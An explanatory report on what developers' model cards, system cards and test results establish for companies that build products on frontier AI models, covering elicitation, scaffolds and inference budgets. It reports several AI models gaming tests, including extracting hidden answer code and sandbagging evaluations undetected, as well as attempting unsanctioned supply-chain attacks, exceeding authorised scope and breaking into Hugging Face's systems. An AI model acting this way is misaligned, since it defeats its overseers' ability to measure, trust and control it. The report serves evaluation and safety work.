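# Model cards and scoped evaluation statements: what frontier AI developers tell the companies that build on their models

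## Why does a company that builds on a model depend on the developer's documents?

A frontier AI developer trains one of the most capable general-purpose AI models and releases it for others to use. The developer tests the model before release and publishes some of the results, usually in a model card or a system card. A model card describes a model's uses, test results and limits. A system card is a longer report on safety and capabilities that often covers the developer's safeguards as well. Readers of these documents include system providers, which are companies that build a product on a model they did not train (EU law calls them "downstream providers"). A system provider adds its own tools, instructions and computing budget, and these can change what the model does. To judge how far the developer's results hold for the finished product, the provider needs to know what each test measured,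 under what conditions it ran and which conclusions it does not support. "Scoped evaluation statement" is a descriptive label, not an established standard, for a note that gives this information alongside a test result.

### The model and the product

Suppose a small software company wants to sell an office agent, a program that does clerical work with little supervision. The company rents access to a general-purpose model, connects it to a web browser and to the customer's mail and files, and writes several pages of instructions. The agent can work on one assignment for up to six hours. For difficult assignments, the program starts ten copies of the agent at once and keeps the best result. The developer's model card has a score for web browsing, another for long tasks, and another for problems on which the model got several attempts. The developer ran those tests separately and never tested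 ten copies of the model working with a browser for six hours.

In this report, the model is the trained network, which takes in text or images and produces an output. The system is the whole product the customer buys, much of which the company builds itself. The scaffold is the software around the model that gives it tools, memory, instructions and a loop in which to act (testers often call theirs a harness). The inference budget is the amount of computation the model may use on one task, measured in time, parallel copies or tokens, which are the fragments of text a model reads and writes. Inference scaling means raising that budget to get better results from an unchanged model. Safeguards are measures that prevent or catch harmful behaviour. Some, such as a trained tendency to refuse certain requests, come with the model. Others, such as a filter on incoming messages or a rule that a person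 must approve every payment, belong to a particular product, so a company that builds a different product has to supply its own.

Testers also differ in elicitation, the effort they make to draw out a model's best performance. The office-agent company may well outdo the developer at this, because it can tune a single product for as long as it likes, while the developer has many capabilities to test before a release date.

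The tested configuration is the model version, scaffold, tools, inference budget and safeguards used in a reported test, and the deployed configuration is the set used in the company's product. A model-level evaluation is a test the developer runs in a configuration it chooses, to inform judgments about the model in general. A system-level evaluation tests the finished product.

The company cannot fill the gaps in its knowledge of a model by studying how the developer built it. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives almost no information about the model's architecture, size, hardware, training computation or training data, and OpenAI cited competition and safety as its reasons. Reusing a model is easy and often takes only a few lines of code that call the developer's service. According to *Aspirations and Practice of ML Model Documentation* (Bhat, Coursey and colleagues, 2023), the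 hard part is understanding the model's scope and quality, and software engineers rely mainly on the documentation for that.

Many products are in this position. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documented 30 prominent agents as of the end of 2025. Nearly all of them run on OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini models. Only four have a system card about the agent itself, and all four come from companies that trained the underlying model. For 25 of the 30, the researchers found no published results of internal safety tests. They worked from public information and gave the companies four weeks to send corrections. Unpublished tests may exist, but customers could not read them.

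One entry in the index closely resembles the case of the office-agent company. HubSpot, which sells business software, lets customers build agents from templates, and the agents run on OpenAI's models. Each customer decides what its agent does and whether a person must approve its actions. Staufer and colleagues write that HubSpot cannot anticipate every setting in which a customer will use an agent, and that the customer cannot inspect how the underlying model behaves. They warn that buyers and regulators who read only the model's documentation may be falsely reassured.

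It would also not be enough for each party to test its own part. In *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, Neumann and Singh (2026) describe an imaginary mental health chatbot that an employer offers to its staff. An employee writes that he feels overwhelmed. A database adds his recent messages about deadlines and late nights, a third-party classifier labels the combined text a crisis, and the language model writes a suitable response to a crisis. His moment of stress leads to a formal report. Every component may have done what its maker designed it to do, and typically no single party can see all of them. Neumann and Singh do not measure how often such chains occur, but the office agent has the same structure because its browser brings in pages that no tester of the model chose.

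### From model cards to system cards

The model card predates today's general-purpose models. In *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) proposed that every released model come with a one- or two-page record, and they presented the idea at a conference in January 2019. They pointed to the electronics industry, where a datasheet describes how a component performs under different test conditions, and saw no equivalent in machine learning. Companies were already selling face-analysis software that made more errors on darker-skinned women, and outsiders discovered this only once the products were in use.

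"Model Cards for Model Reporting" proposes cards for a wide range of readers, from policymakers to the people whom a model's outputs affect. These readers include software developers who build products on a model's predictions and organisations that are deciding whether to adopt a model. System providers today therefore want much of what cards were originally meant to provide.

Mitchell and colleagues worked their proposal through on two models, one of which detects smiles in photographs. The nine sections of the card, with the entries for the smile detector, are these:

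| Section | What belongs in it | Entry for the smile detector |
|---|---|---|
| Model details | Maker, date, version, type of model, licence, contact | Google and University of Toronto researchers, 2018, version 1; a convolutional neural network |
| Intended use | Uses and users the maker had in mind; uses out of scope | Fun applications such as cartoon smiles on photographs; unsuitable for detecting emotion |
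| Factors | Groups of people, instruments and surroundings that may affect performance | Gender and age in the tests; race, skin type, camera and lighting relevant but absent from them |
| Metrics | Measures of performance and decision thresholds | Four error rates at a threshold of 0.5 |
| Evaluation data | Test datasets and the reasons for choosing them | Test portion of CelebA, a public set of celebrity photographs |
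| Training data | The same for training, as far as the maker can disclose it | Training portion of CelebA |
| Quantitative analyses | Results for each factor and for combinations of factors | Error rates by age and gender, with 95% confidence intervals |
| Ethical considerations | Sensitive data, risks, steps to reduce them | Faces of public figures only |
| Caveats and recommendations | Remaining concerns and further tests | No results by race or skin type; gender in two classes only |

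A card like this can be short because the model does one thing. A buyer can change little beyond who is in the picture, which camera took it and how good the light was, so the developer can list the factors that matter and mark the ones it tested. Mitchell and colleagues ask developers to list both the relevant factors and the reported factors, and to explain any difference between them.

The smile detector was wrong much more often when it labelled older men as smiling than when it labelled other groups as smiling, and it missed a larger share of real smiles among men as a whole. From these results, the authors concluded that the model might suit an application that looks for happy moments in a photo collection, where finding a smile matters more than confirming that there is none, but might not suit a diverse public.

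Their second example is a classifier that scores online comments for toxicity. The first version did badly on comments that contained words such as "gay" and "lesbian", and the fifth was far more even. Because versions can differ this much, Mitchell and colleagues wanted a new card with each release. They also noted that a card's usefulness depends on the integrity of the people who write it, and they doubted that anyone could soon standardise cards tightly enough to prevent misleading ones.

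Many teams adopted the name "model card" without including all the content it called for. Bhat and colleagues graded 50 cards from popular models on Hugging Face, a site that hosts models for download, along with cards from other sources, including the code-sharing site GitHub. Their rubric was based on the nine sections. Most teams had not written enough for a reader to decide whether to adopt the model. Explanations of the evaluation statistics were among the weakest parts.

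Another difficulty is that even a carefully completed model card cannot list all the relevant factors for a general-purpose model, because every product brings its own. OpenAI, for example, introduced GPT-4 as a model with potential in a wide range of applications, such as dialogue systems, summarisation and translation. For the office agent, the factors would include the websites it visits, the mail it reads and the length of its runs.

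The same difficulty affects the choice of tests. OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* explains that whether a text does harm depends heavily on how people use it. The company's assessment of harmful content could not account for this, so it concentrated on content with the potential for harm in any setting. That is sensible for a developer with many unknown customers, but it leaves out harms that depend on the setting, including those specific to the one setting a system provider has to worry about.

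The system card started from a related worry about products with many parts. Meta published its first one in February 2022, for the ranking of posts in the Instagram feed. Meta argued in *System Cards, a new resource for understanding how AI systems work* (2022) that the same type of image classifier can flag harmful posts in one system and recommend posts in another, so a card about the classifier gives an incomplete picture of either system. In *System-Level Transparency of Machine Learning*, Alsallakh, Cheema and colleagues (2022) presented the accompanying proposal for an overview of a system's components, how they interact, and how the system uses data.

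Meta was describing a finished product that it ran itself. A year later, OpenAI drew on both model cards and system cards for its GPT-4 card, and it says in a footnote that the system includes use policies, access controls and monitoring for abuse. But that system is OpenAI's and does not include the office-agent company's scaffold, filters or ten parallel copies, so the word "system" on the cover is no reason to expect the card to describe a product like the company's own.

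OpenAI also said that the card does not cover image capabilities or custom fine-tuning (further training of the model for a customer's purposes). It disclosed that it had studied two versions of GPT-4, an early one with minimal safety measures and the one it launched, and that the card's discussion of risks often refers to the early one. A reader who misses this will mistake findings about the early version for findings about the launched version.

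Later cards show the same layering. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card*, on an image generator, separates improvements to the model from safeguards placed around it. One safeguard is that ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, declines in some contexts to write a prompt for the image model. A provider that used the image model without ChatGPT would presumably lose that protection. The conclusion of OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) encourages further exploration of "how tool use might advance model capabilities", which is more or less what the office-agent company needs to find out.

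### Gains from outside the model

Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026) treat this as a general problem for AI governance in *Position*, a preprint published in June. Nine of the eleven authors work at Google DeepMind, a frontier developer, and the other two at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation. They observe that much regulation and most developers' own safety frameworks apply to the model. The developer looks for dangerous capabilities before release and chooses its safeguards accordingly. This approach assumes that a model's capabilities depend mainly on the computation and data used to train it.

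Against that assumption they set what they call non-model gains, which they define as "capability improvements that do not stem from pre-training or standard post-training techniques". Pre-training is the first and broadest phase of training, in which a language model learns to predict text; post-training is the tuning that follows. The authors distinguish three kinds of non-model gain that exist today:

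- Inference gain comes from more computation at the time of use. The office agent's long runs and parallel copies belong here. With enough of it, a small model can sometimes match a larger one.
- Systems gain comes from what someone builds around or onto the released model: tools, scaffolds, elaborate instructions, teams of cooperating agents, fine-tuning for a narrow purpose. The office agent's browser and instructions are of this kind.
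- Asset gain comes from combining the model with something its developer and testers did not have. The authors are thinking mostly of governments, with their classified data, undisclosed software flaws and specialised hardware.

The line between model and non-model gains is not always clear. Fine-tuning for a special purpose after standard training counts as a non-model gain, even though it changes the model. Different kinds of non-model gain can also combine. An agent that hunts for security flaws does better than the bare model partly because it has tools and partly because it has the budget to try many attacks. The authors expect further gains from robots, models that keep learning after release and the large number of AI systems in use.

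Developers try to test for all this in advance, and they have reportedly moved from asking what a model can do to asking what somebody with given resources could get out of it in a given time. Several obstacles prevent a complete answer. Pre-training a frontier model is prohibitively expensive for almost everyone, but a scaffold can be cheap, so far more people can experiment with scaffolds than any developer employs. Once somebody finds a scaffold that works, the recipe circulates freely, possibly long after the developer finished its tests. More complicated scaffolds also become worthwhile as models improve, so the number of combinations worth trying grows with each release. Finally, developers cannot test with restricted assets that they are not allowed to have.

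Goemans and colleagues consider the objection that the model still limits what a system can do. Many of the best-known demonstrations of systems gain used models at or near the frontier, including Big Sleep, the Google DeepMind system that was the first agent of its type to find a previously unknown software vulnerability. Goemans and colleagues accept that model-level work remains necessary and ask only that other measures complement it. If the model limits what a scaffold can achieve, the developer's results are still evidence about a system provider's product, though incomplete.

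In their discussion of how to govern systems, Goemans and colleagues write that where a product calls for technically advanced safety work, the developer can make the system provider's job easier "by issuing detailed model cards and conveying the purpose and limitations of evaluations" at the model level. This is one sentence, offered as an example, in a paper that also covers cloud computing, corporate structure and the resilience of society. Documentation is not among the four priorities in the paper's closing call to action. The paper gives a reason for scoped evaluation statements but does not specify how detailed a card should be, what counts as a limitation, or whether the information should be public or go to customers in confidence. Mitchell's older request, that developers list the relevant factors beside the ones they tested and explain the difference, is more specific than anything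 in the paper.

Detailed statements about dangerous capabilities matter most to a minority of the companies that build on frontier models. According to the paper, most systems built on these models, such as language-learning apps, legal assistants and customer service agents, do not meaningfully advance the capability frontier, and requiring their providers to adopt frontier safety practices beyond what existing law demands is unlikely to be feasible or useful. The paper focuses instead on third-party products that are significantly more capable than their base model, such as a coding assistant or a general-purpose agent, and above all on systems for programming, cybersecurity or AI research. A customer service company has simpler questions, such as how often the model invents an answer, which are closer to what the original model cards were for.

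Goemans and colleagues admit that it is difficult to pick out this minority from the large number of system providers, and a provider may have trouble telling whether it belongs. A browser and a page of instructions are now ordinary additions, but running ten copies for six hours may take the office agent beyond anything the developer saw in its tests. The company can tell only if the developer has disclosed the configuration it tested.

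## What does a developer's test result establish, and what does it leave open?

Even if the developer has told the office-agent company exactly how it tested the model, the company still has to work out what the results show, which depends on the question each test was designed to answer. Developers test to rule out a dangerous level of capability, to compare models, to measure how often a model misbehaves, and to find out whether safeguards work. A result that is useful for one of these purposes may be useless for another.

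### What developers test for

Several frontier developers publish safety frameworks that name capabilities too risky to release without sufficient safeguards, such as the ability to help people with basic technical training to make and use a biological weapon. Much pre-release testing checks whether a new model has reached a threshold of this kind. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report by an industry association, describes three common methods:

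- A relative assessment compares the new model with one the developer has already judged safe. If the new model is weaker across the board, the developer can stop there.
- A bottleneck assessment looks for a particular skill that experts think holds attackers back, such as laboratory technique. If the model cannot supply the skill, the obstacle remains.
- A threat simulation takes people through a substantial part of an attack in a harmless form, some with the model and some without, and measures how much the model helps.

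A relative assessment can also depend on safeguards. The developer may show that the new model performs about as well as an earlier one that specific safeguards made safe, and then apply similar safeguards to the new model. A system provider that uses the new model without those safeguards can't rely on the developer's conclusion that it is safe.

In its system card for the GPT-5.6 models, OpenAI concluded that none of them reached Critical, the highest level of its risk framework, in cybersecurity. Two of them, Sol and Terra, could find vulnerabilities and pieces of exploits, but in testing they could not carry out autonomous attacks from start to finish against hardened targets. The office-agent company can infer that OpenAI tested for such attacks and saw none succeed, but not that its own agent is harmless. An agent far below the Critical threshold can still pay the wrong invoice or forward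 a confidential file.

Models must be tested under the same conditions to be compared. The Forum's report recommends using consistent prompts, checking that test questions did not leak into the training data, and distinguishing a model that cannot answer from one that refuses. With these steps, a system provider can use the ranking to choose between models for a job similar to the one tested. But the provider cannot tell from the ranking how much the models will differ in its own scaffold, or whether either is good enough.

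Rankings also go out of date. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, found in 2026 that two models anyone can download had cyber capabilities similar to those of closed models released four to seven months earlier. AISI warned that this finding does not predict whether later downloadable models will match the most recent jumps in closed models' capabilities.

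A misbehaviour rate is the share of test runs in which a model did something it should not have done, such as exceeding its instructions. It is an average over situations that the tester picked. A high rate gives a company building on the model a reason to restrict what its agent can access, but the company cannot predict incidents by multiplying the rate by its number of customers. Some models also recognise that they are being tested and may behave differently because of it, which is a growing problem. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra.

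Safeguard tests measure how well a set of protections resists attempts to get past it. OpenAI describes several layers for GPT-6 Astra, including trained refusals, offline detection of abuse and classifiers (separate programs that screen for dangerous content). OpenAI retried jailbreaks (tricks for getting past refusals) from earlier rounds of testing and ran new automated attacks. A good result is evidence that this combination resists those attacks. It does not cover a system provider's own filter, and it may not hold for the next version. OpenAI, as quoted by thezvi, said it adjusted the refusals of both GPT-6.2 models after their resistance to jailbreaks had weakened.

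### Why a failed test does not set a ceiling

In a test of dangerous capabilities, a success proves more than a failure does. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, argue that tests can establish a lower bound on what a model can do but never an upper bound. Both authors work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley. Their argument has these steps:

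1. If a model completes a task, it is able to do at least that much.
2. If it fails, either it lacks the ability or the tester did not draw the ability out.
3. Nobody has a principled method for telling whether a tester has drawn out the best a model can give.
4. Further training, a new scaffold or a new way of working with the model can turn failures into successes.
5. A failure is therefore not, on its own, strong evidence that the model lacks the ability.

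The paper supports the fourth step with an old case. GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of one class of software flaws in a published benchmark. After another team built a better scaffold, the model exploited 71% on a single attempt and 100% when allowed several.

A recent AISI test shows that a time limit can matter as much. AISI built Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong security and no planted route for an attacker, and expected every model released in 2026 to fail against it. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra took over the target systems in all 12 completed runs, with a median time of 15.4 hours and cost of $168. Had AISI stopped each run after six hours, the limit for the office agent, it would have recorded at least half of them as failures. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test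 in five hours* reports AISI's view that the results show minimum capabilities and that the models can probably do more.

A success counts only for the conditions in which it happened. AISI ran Zero Energy with the model's safeguards disabled, nobody responding to alerts, and software that lacked the latest patches. It also turned off one family of Windows protections for technical reasons. Mathur explains in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that a setup error gave the models more access than AISI had intended, so they effectively began inside the network, though without login credentials. OpenAI responded that AISI had tested a pre-release version and that the released model has stricter safeguards, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*.

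The result is still alarming, but it is a lower bound for an attack on a small, unwatched network from a favourable starting point. In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, Peter Haigh, deputy technology chief of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, says the test does not prove that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation, or that a model could evade a capable security team. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports a similar limit on one of its findings. The model exploited a flaw in a common browser, but one of the browser's protective layers was disabled for the test, so the exploit alone would not fully compromise an ordinary browser.

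A model can pass a test by exploiting a bug in it, without showing the skill the test is meant to measure. AISI checked its cyber tests for cheating and found attempts by every model it examined. Even treating a pass as a lower bound on a model's ability therefore requires someone to check how the model passed.

A model's failure to carry out an attack is still some evidence that it can't. GPT-5.6 Sol failed Zero Energy on every attempt, which fits OpenAI's earlier finding about hardened targets. When two testers using different targets both fail to get an attack out of a model, it becomes more likely that the model can't carry one out under similar conditions. Barnett and Thiergart argue only that a failed test is not strong evidence by itself. The evidence is stronger when testers try harder, so developers have good reason to report how hard they tried.

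### A ceiling for a particular actor

Developers can reply that nobody needs to know the upper limit of a model's capabilities, which Goemans and colleagues call "an increasingly elusive target". A claim about what one actor could do with stated resources in a stated time is limited enough to be worth testing.

Let C(*r*, *t*) be the best performance that any actor with resources *r* can get from the model in time *t*. A tester working within the same limits cannot score higher than C(*r*, *t*), so the tester's score *c* is a lower bound on it. To set an upper bound, the tester needs a score at least as high as C(*r*, *t*), which it can get by matching the best work possible within those limits or by using means that such an actor does not have.

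Barnett and Thiergart accept that this is possible in principle when the danger is misuse by people. A tester can use a version of the model that has had no safety training, or fine-tune the model for the dangerous task, while outsiders reach it only through a monitored service. Testers lose this advantage if the developer publishes the weights (the numbers that make up the trained network) or somebody steals them. They think testers can probably outdo amateurs, but are less sure about states, which have their own specialists and keep their abilities secret. They also thought it extremely likely that the tests of 2024 overlooked important threats or underestimated what models could do.

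The reply therefore works best for a modest actor, a short period and a tester with clearly greater means. Within those limits, it improves on a bare "not capable" and lets a system provider compare it with its own plans. A ceiling for a novice with a chat window and two weeks does not cover the office-agent company, whose engineers can spend months tuning a product that runs ten copies of the model at once. The company can see this immediately if the developer names the actor it had in mind.

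A bounded claim also needs to state when the test was done. Goemans and colleagues suggest that developers retest released models when new techniques appear. Without a retest, a company that adopts a scaffold invented after the original test should not rely on that test's upper bound.

### What a "not capable" finding assumes

To test whether a model has a dangerous ability, a developer typically works out how the model could cause harm, designs tasks as proxies for the harmful ones, and tries to get the model to do them. If the model fails, the developer concludes that it probably lacks the ability. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) identifies three assumptions behind that conclusion. Each is harder to defend when the concern is a model acting on its own rather than a person misusing it.

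| Assumption | If a person misuses the model | If the model acts on its own |
|---|---|---|
| The tester has considered every relevant route to harm | The tester must find every route that attackers could find, which may be possible with expert help | The model may notice routes that no human has thought of |
| A model that fails the proxy task cannot do the dangerous one | The tester must understand the routes as well as attackers do | The model may succeed in a way that does not need the proxy skill |
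| The tester has drawn out enough of the model's ability | The tester must outdo the attackers, and special access to the model helps | The tester must come close to the model's true limit, and no one knows how to show that it has |

The first assumption can fail even when specialists build the test. Outside security experts helped AISI with Zero Energy, but the models still reached protected systems through an unintended fault in a router. The second assumption matters most for a bottleneck assessment, whose conclusion no longer holds if an attacker can bypass the bottleneck. A threat simulation relies less on this assumption because the simulation covers more of the attack.

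Deliberate underperformance, which researchers call sandbagging, could undermine the third assumption. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) describes tests in which GPT-6 Astra, when researchers instructed it to evade monitoring, could do badly on evaluations without being detected. A low score from Astra therefore needs more supporting evidence than one from a model that could not hide its underperformance. The finding does not show that Astra underperforms unprompted, and OpenAI stressed that the researchers had pushed the model to do this.

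Test results for more ordinary failures rest on the same assumptions. If a developer reported no leaks of confidential files in a test with one mailbox, the office-agent company would have to ask whether the developer had considered instructions hidden in a web page, whether one mailbox fairly represents a whole office, and whether the test gave the model as many chances to go wrong as ten copies would have in six hours.

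Barnett and Thiergart want regulators to require developers to publish and justify their assumptions, with review by outside experts. For high-risk systems, they would halt development if the justifications were inadequate. This rule is severe because they believe that many of the assumptions cannot be justified well at present. They rely on reasoning and examples from other people's work, and they do not estimate how often each assumption fails in practice. But a system provider can use their list of assumptions without supporting a halt. They think testing is worthwhile even when the assumptions are shaky, but they oppose using the results to argue that a system is safe.

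They are even more doubtful about forecasts for future models. A forecast assumes, among other things, that milder warning signs will appear before a dangerous capability does, early enough for somebody to act. They see no rigorous way to justify this assumption. When a developer releases a new version of a model, a company building on it should therefore not assume that an old "not capable" finding still holds.

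### One model, three time horizons

METR, an organisation that evaluates frontier models, measures a model's "50% time horizon". A horizon of ten hours means that the model succeeds half the time at tasks that take a skilled person about ten hours. As eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* points out, the horizon does not measure how long a model can run. The office-agent company could not conclude from a ten-hour horizon that it can leave an agent alone for ten hours.

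When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol on its software tasks, it detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had evaluated on the same kind of scaffold. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits bugs in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. On one task, for example, Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR then calculated the horizon in three ways:

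| Treatment of the cheating attempts | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

The three figures come from the same model and tasks, scored in different ways. Leaving out the doubtful runs produced the widest interval because it removed all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate. METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It also thinks the scaffold's prompts and the wording of the tasks can affect how often a model cheats, so another tester might have had fewer doubtful runs to classify.

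A system provider can still choose the figure that suits its question. For the office agent, a report that the model produced by finding the answer key counts as failed work, so the most relevant of the three figures is 11.3 hours, with an interval that starts at five hours. The high rate of cheating may be more useful to the company, because it plans to give the same sort of model access to a customer's files.

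METR still judged that Sol's software and research abilities were not significantly beyond those of other leading models, and that Sol did not reach OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. It based this on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in capabilities. People usually estimate an upper limit on capabilities this way, by combining a weak test result with other evidence, so the limit is only as reliable as that evidence. METR also worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI had to approve the post. METR says that OpenAI's review did not change its conclusions, but it warns the public not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

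### A misbehaviour rate without the filters

AISI also tested a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra, entirely in simulation, for unsanctioned attacks on the software supply chain, meaning attempts to tamper with software that other people use. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra completed an attack in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none. AISI had switched off OpenAI's cyber classifiers, which are meant to block this activity. OpenAI says the classifiers were off in another AISI test so that the tester could measure what the underlying model can do.

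The 29.2% comes from tests of an early version of the model, without its filters, in situations that AISI had built to look for this behaviour, so it does not estimate how often the safeguarded product would carry out such an attack. AISI names simulation awareness as the main limitation, since Astra may have acted differently once it noticed signs that its surroundings were artificial. AISI still considers it possible that the model would attempt something similar outside a simulation. A system provider may take the result as a reason not to rely on the model's own restraint, and to find out which of OpenAI's filters will cover its product.

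Astra often asked for permission before an attack, and an automated reply told it to use its best judgement. It sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automatic. A product whose scaffold sends these requests to a person might produce a different rate with the same model. The office-agent company would have to test that itself, and it should not copy the automated reply.

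OpenAI's own test ranked the two models in the opposite order from AISI's. After its agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during a cyber evaluation in July 2026, OpenAI built a test of whether a model goes beyond its authorised scope when it faces a difficult or impossible task. Without production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases and GPT-6 Astra in none. The results probably differ from AISI's because the two tests put the models in different situations, and a model can improve in one while it gets worse in another. Missing safeguards cannot explain the difference, because both testers had removed them.

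Readers also need the sample size to interpret the zero. If a tester sees no failures in 100 independent runs, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3% at the usual 95% confidence level. With no failures in 1,000 runs, it could be as high as about 0.3%. These limits apply only to cases like those in the test. To choose between Sol and Astra on these figures, the office-agent company would need to know whose test cases are more like a customer's mailbox and browser.

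## How much can an untested scaffold or a larger budget change the result?

A new scaffold or a larger inference budget can have no effect on a test result, or it can turn most of a model's failures into successes. How much the result changes depends on the model, the task, and whether the product has a way to distinguish good attempts from bad ones. The office agent's running time, number of attempts and tools all differ from those in its developer's tests.

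### Five ways to get more from the same model

| Mechanism | What the system provider changes | Does it need a reliable checker? |
|---|---|---|
| Longer reasoning | The model gets more tokens or time for one attempt | No, but it helps most where the model can test its work along the way |
| Repeated attempts | The model tries a task several times and the system keeps one result | Yes, to pick the right result |
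| Parallel agents | Several copies work at once, on the same task or on parts of it | Yes, if they compete; if they divide the work, something must merge the parts correctly |
| Tools | The model can search, run code or operate other software | No, and some tools act as checkers themselves |
| Context management | The scaffold decides which earlier material the model can still see late in a long run | No |

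A checker is anything that can tell whether an answer is right, such as a program's tests, a ledger that has to balance or a person who reads the draft. It lets a system pick out a correct answer from repeated attempts. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. A model that solves a task 20% of the time will solve it at least once in ten attempts 89% of the time. A system with a perfect checker gives the customer a correct answer at that 89% rate, while one that picks among the ten results at random does so only 20% of the time, at ten times the cost of a single attempt.

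Li, Ming and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents*, measured how much agents gain from repeated attempts when they must choose the final answer themselves. They tested models from 2025 on search, coding, reasoning and tool-use tasks. Going from one attempt to four raised the chance that at least one was correct by about half on average. The models then chose among their own attempts by judging each one, comparing them in pairs or taking a majority vote. All three methods fell short of what a perfect checker would have achieved, and sometimes the chosen answers got worse as the number of attempts grew. GPT-5, used as an outside judge, was generally worse at judging the attempts than the models that had made them.

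The office agent keeps "the best result" of ten, so the quality of its work depends on how well the system chooses. Choosing is easy when an invoice total must match the ledger, but much harder when the system has to find the most faithful of ten contract summaries.

Feedback during a run can also change the result. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, a study led from AISI, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) let models submit as many answers as they liked, and in one version of the test told them whether each answer was correct. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, the extra submissions added 25.2 percentage points with feedback and 9.3 points without it. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, feedback made no significant difference.

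Even the 9.3 points overstate what a product without a checker would deliver, because the researchers counted a run as successful if any of its submissions was correct. When they counted only the first or only the last submission, scores fell on most benchmarks. The drop was largest on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, where models often reached a good answer and then abandoned it. A system provider that sees a high score "in ten attempts" on a model card therefore needs to know who or what selected the successful attempt.

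McFadyen and colleagues also compared one long run with ten short ones that shared the same total budget, again counting a task as solved if any run solved it. The ten short runs raised the score from 42% to 61% on Humanity's Last Exam, but by only three to six points on FrontierMath and two software benchmarks, where a run needs many steps to make progress. Three of the newer models did worse on FrontierMath with ten short runs than with one long one. The office agent does not face this trade-off because each of its copies gets the full six hours, but the company pays for ten times the computation, and the developer may never have tested with that much. Neither study covers agents that divide a job and exchange messages, so a provider that builds such a team has less published evidence to use.

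### What a larger budget buys

Evaluators have measured the effect of longer runs most thoroughly in cybersecurity. AISI and the security company Irregular each gave frontier models much larger budgets than testers normally allow, up to 50 million tokens per attempt in AISI's case. According to AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, the success rate rose by about the same amount each time the budget doubled. The models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget was raised from 10 million to 50 million tokens. A run at the full limit cost about $10 on average, so a customer could exceed a typical test budget for little money.

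Tests with a small token budget underestimate agents most on long tasks. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that the tokens an agent needs rise with the time a skilled person would need, so a cap cuts off the longest tasks first. One simulated attack on a company network would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens. AISI also estimated that the longest cyber tasks the best models could complete four times out of five were about two hours long with 2.5 million tokens and about 14 hours long with 50 million. The office agent's customers will presumably give it long assignments, the kind that capped tests measure least accurately.

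A low cap can still be a sensible choice for comparing models from year to year, as long as it stays constant. AISI kept the limit of 2.5 million tokens for its long-running series on cyber capabilities because, without it, models succeeded too often for anyone to calculate a time horizon. AISI states that the cap and its simple scaffold make the models look weaker than they are, so anyone who wants to know what a product can do needs the result at that product's budget.

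*Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, an AISI study of seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026, reports gains of up to 59% on two simulated networks when the budget rose from 10 million to 100 million tokens. The researchers saw no plateau, and the operator needed no particular technical sophistication to use the larger budget.

These results do not carry over to every kind of work. McFadyen and colleagues ran six models on five benchmarks outside cybersecurity and compared the score at the usual published budget with the score at a larger one:

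| Benchmark | Usual budget in tokens | Budget in the study | Mean gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 ± 11.0 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 ± 10.4 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 ± 1.0 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 ± 0.3 |
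| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 ± 0.4 |

On the two benchmarks with large gains, the spread is almost as wide as the gain, so the average is a poor guide to how much any one model will gain. FrontierMath also contributed only twelve problems. Scores on the two software benchmarks rose little because testers already use large budgets for them. At lower budgets, AISI reports a gain of about 25% on the same two benchmarks when the budget rises from 1 million to 10 million tokens. HealthBench's usual budget is tiny, but models gained almost nothing from hundreds of times more. AISI suggests that extra computation helps most where an agent can check its own work, for example by running code or testing an exploit.

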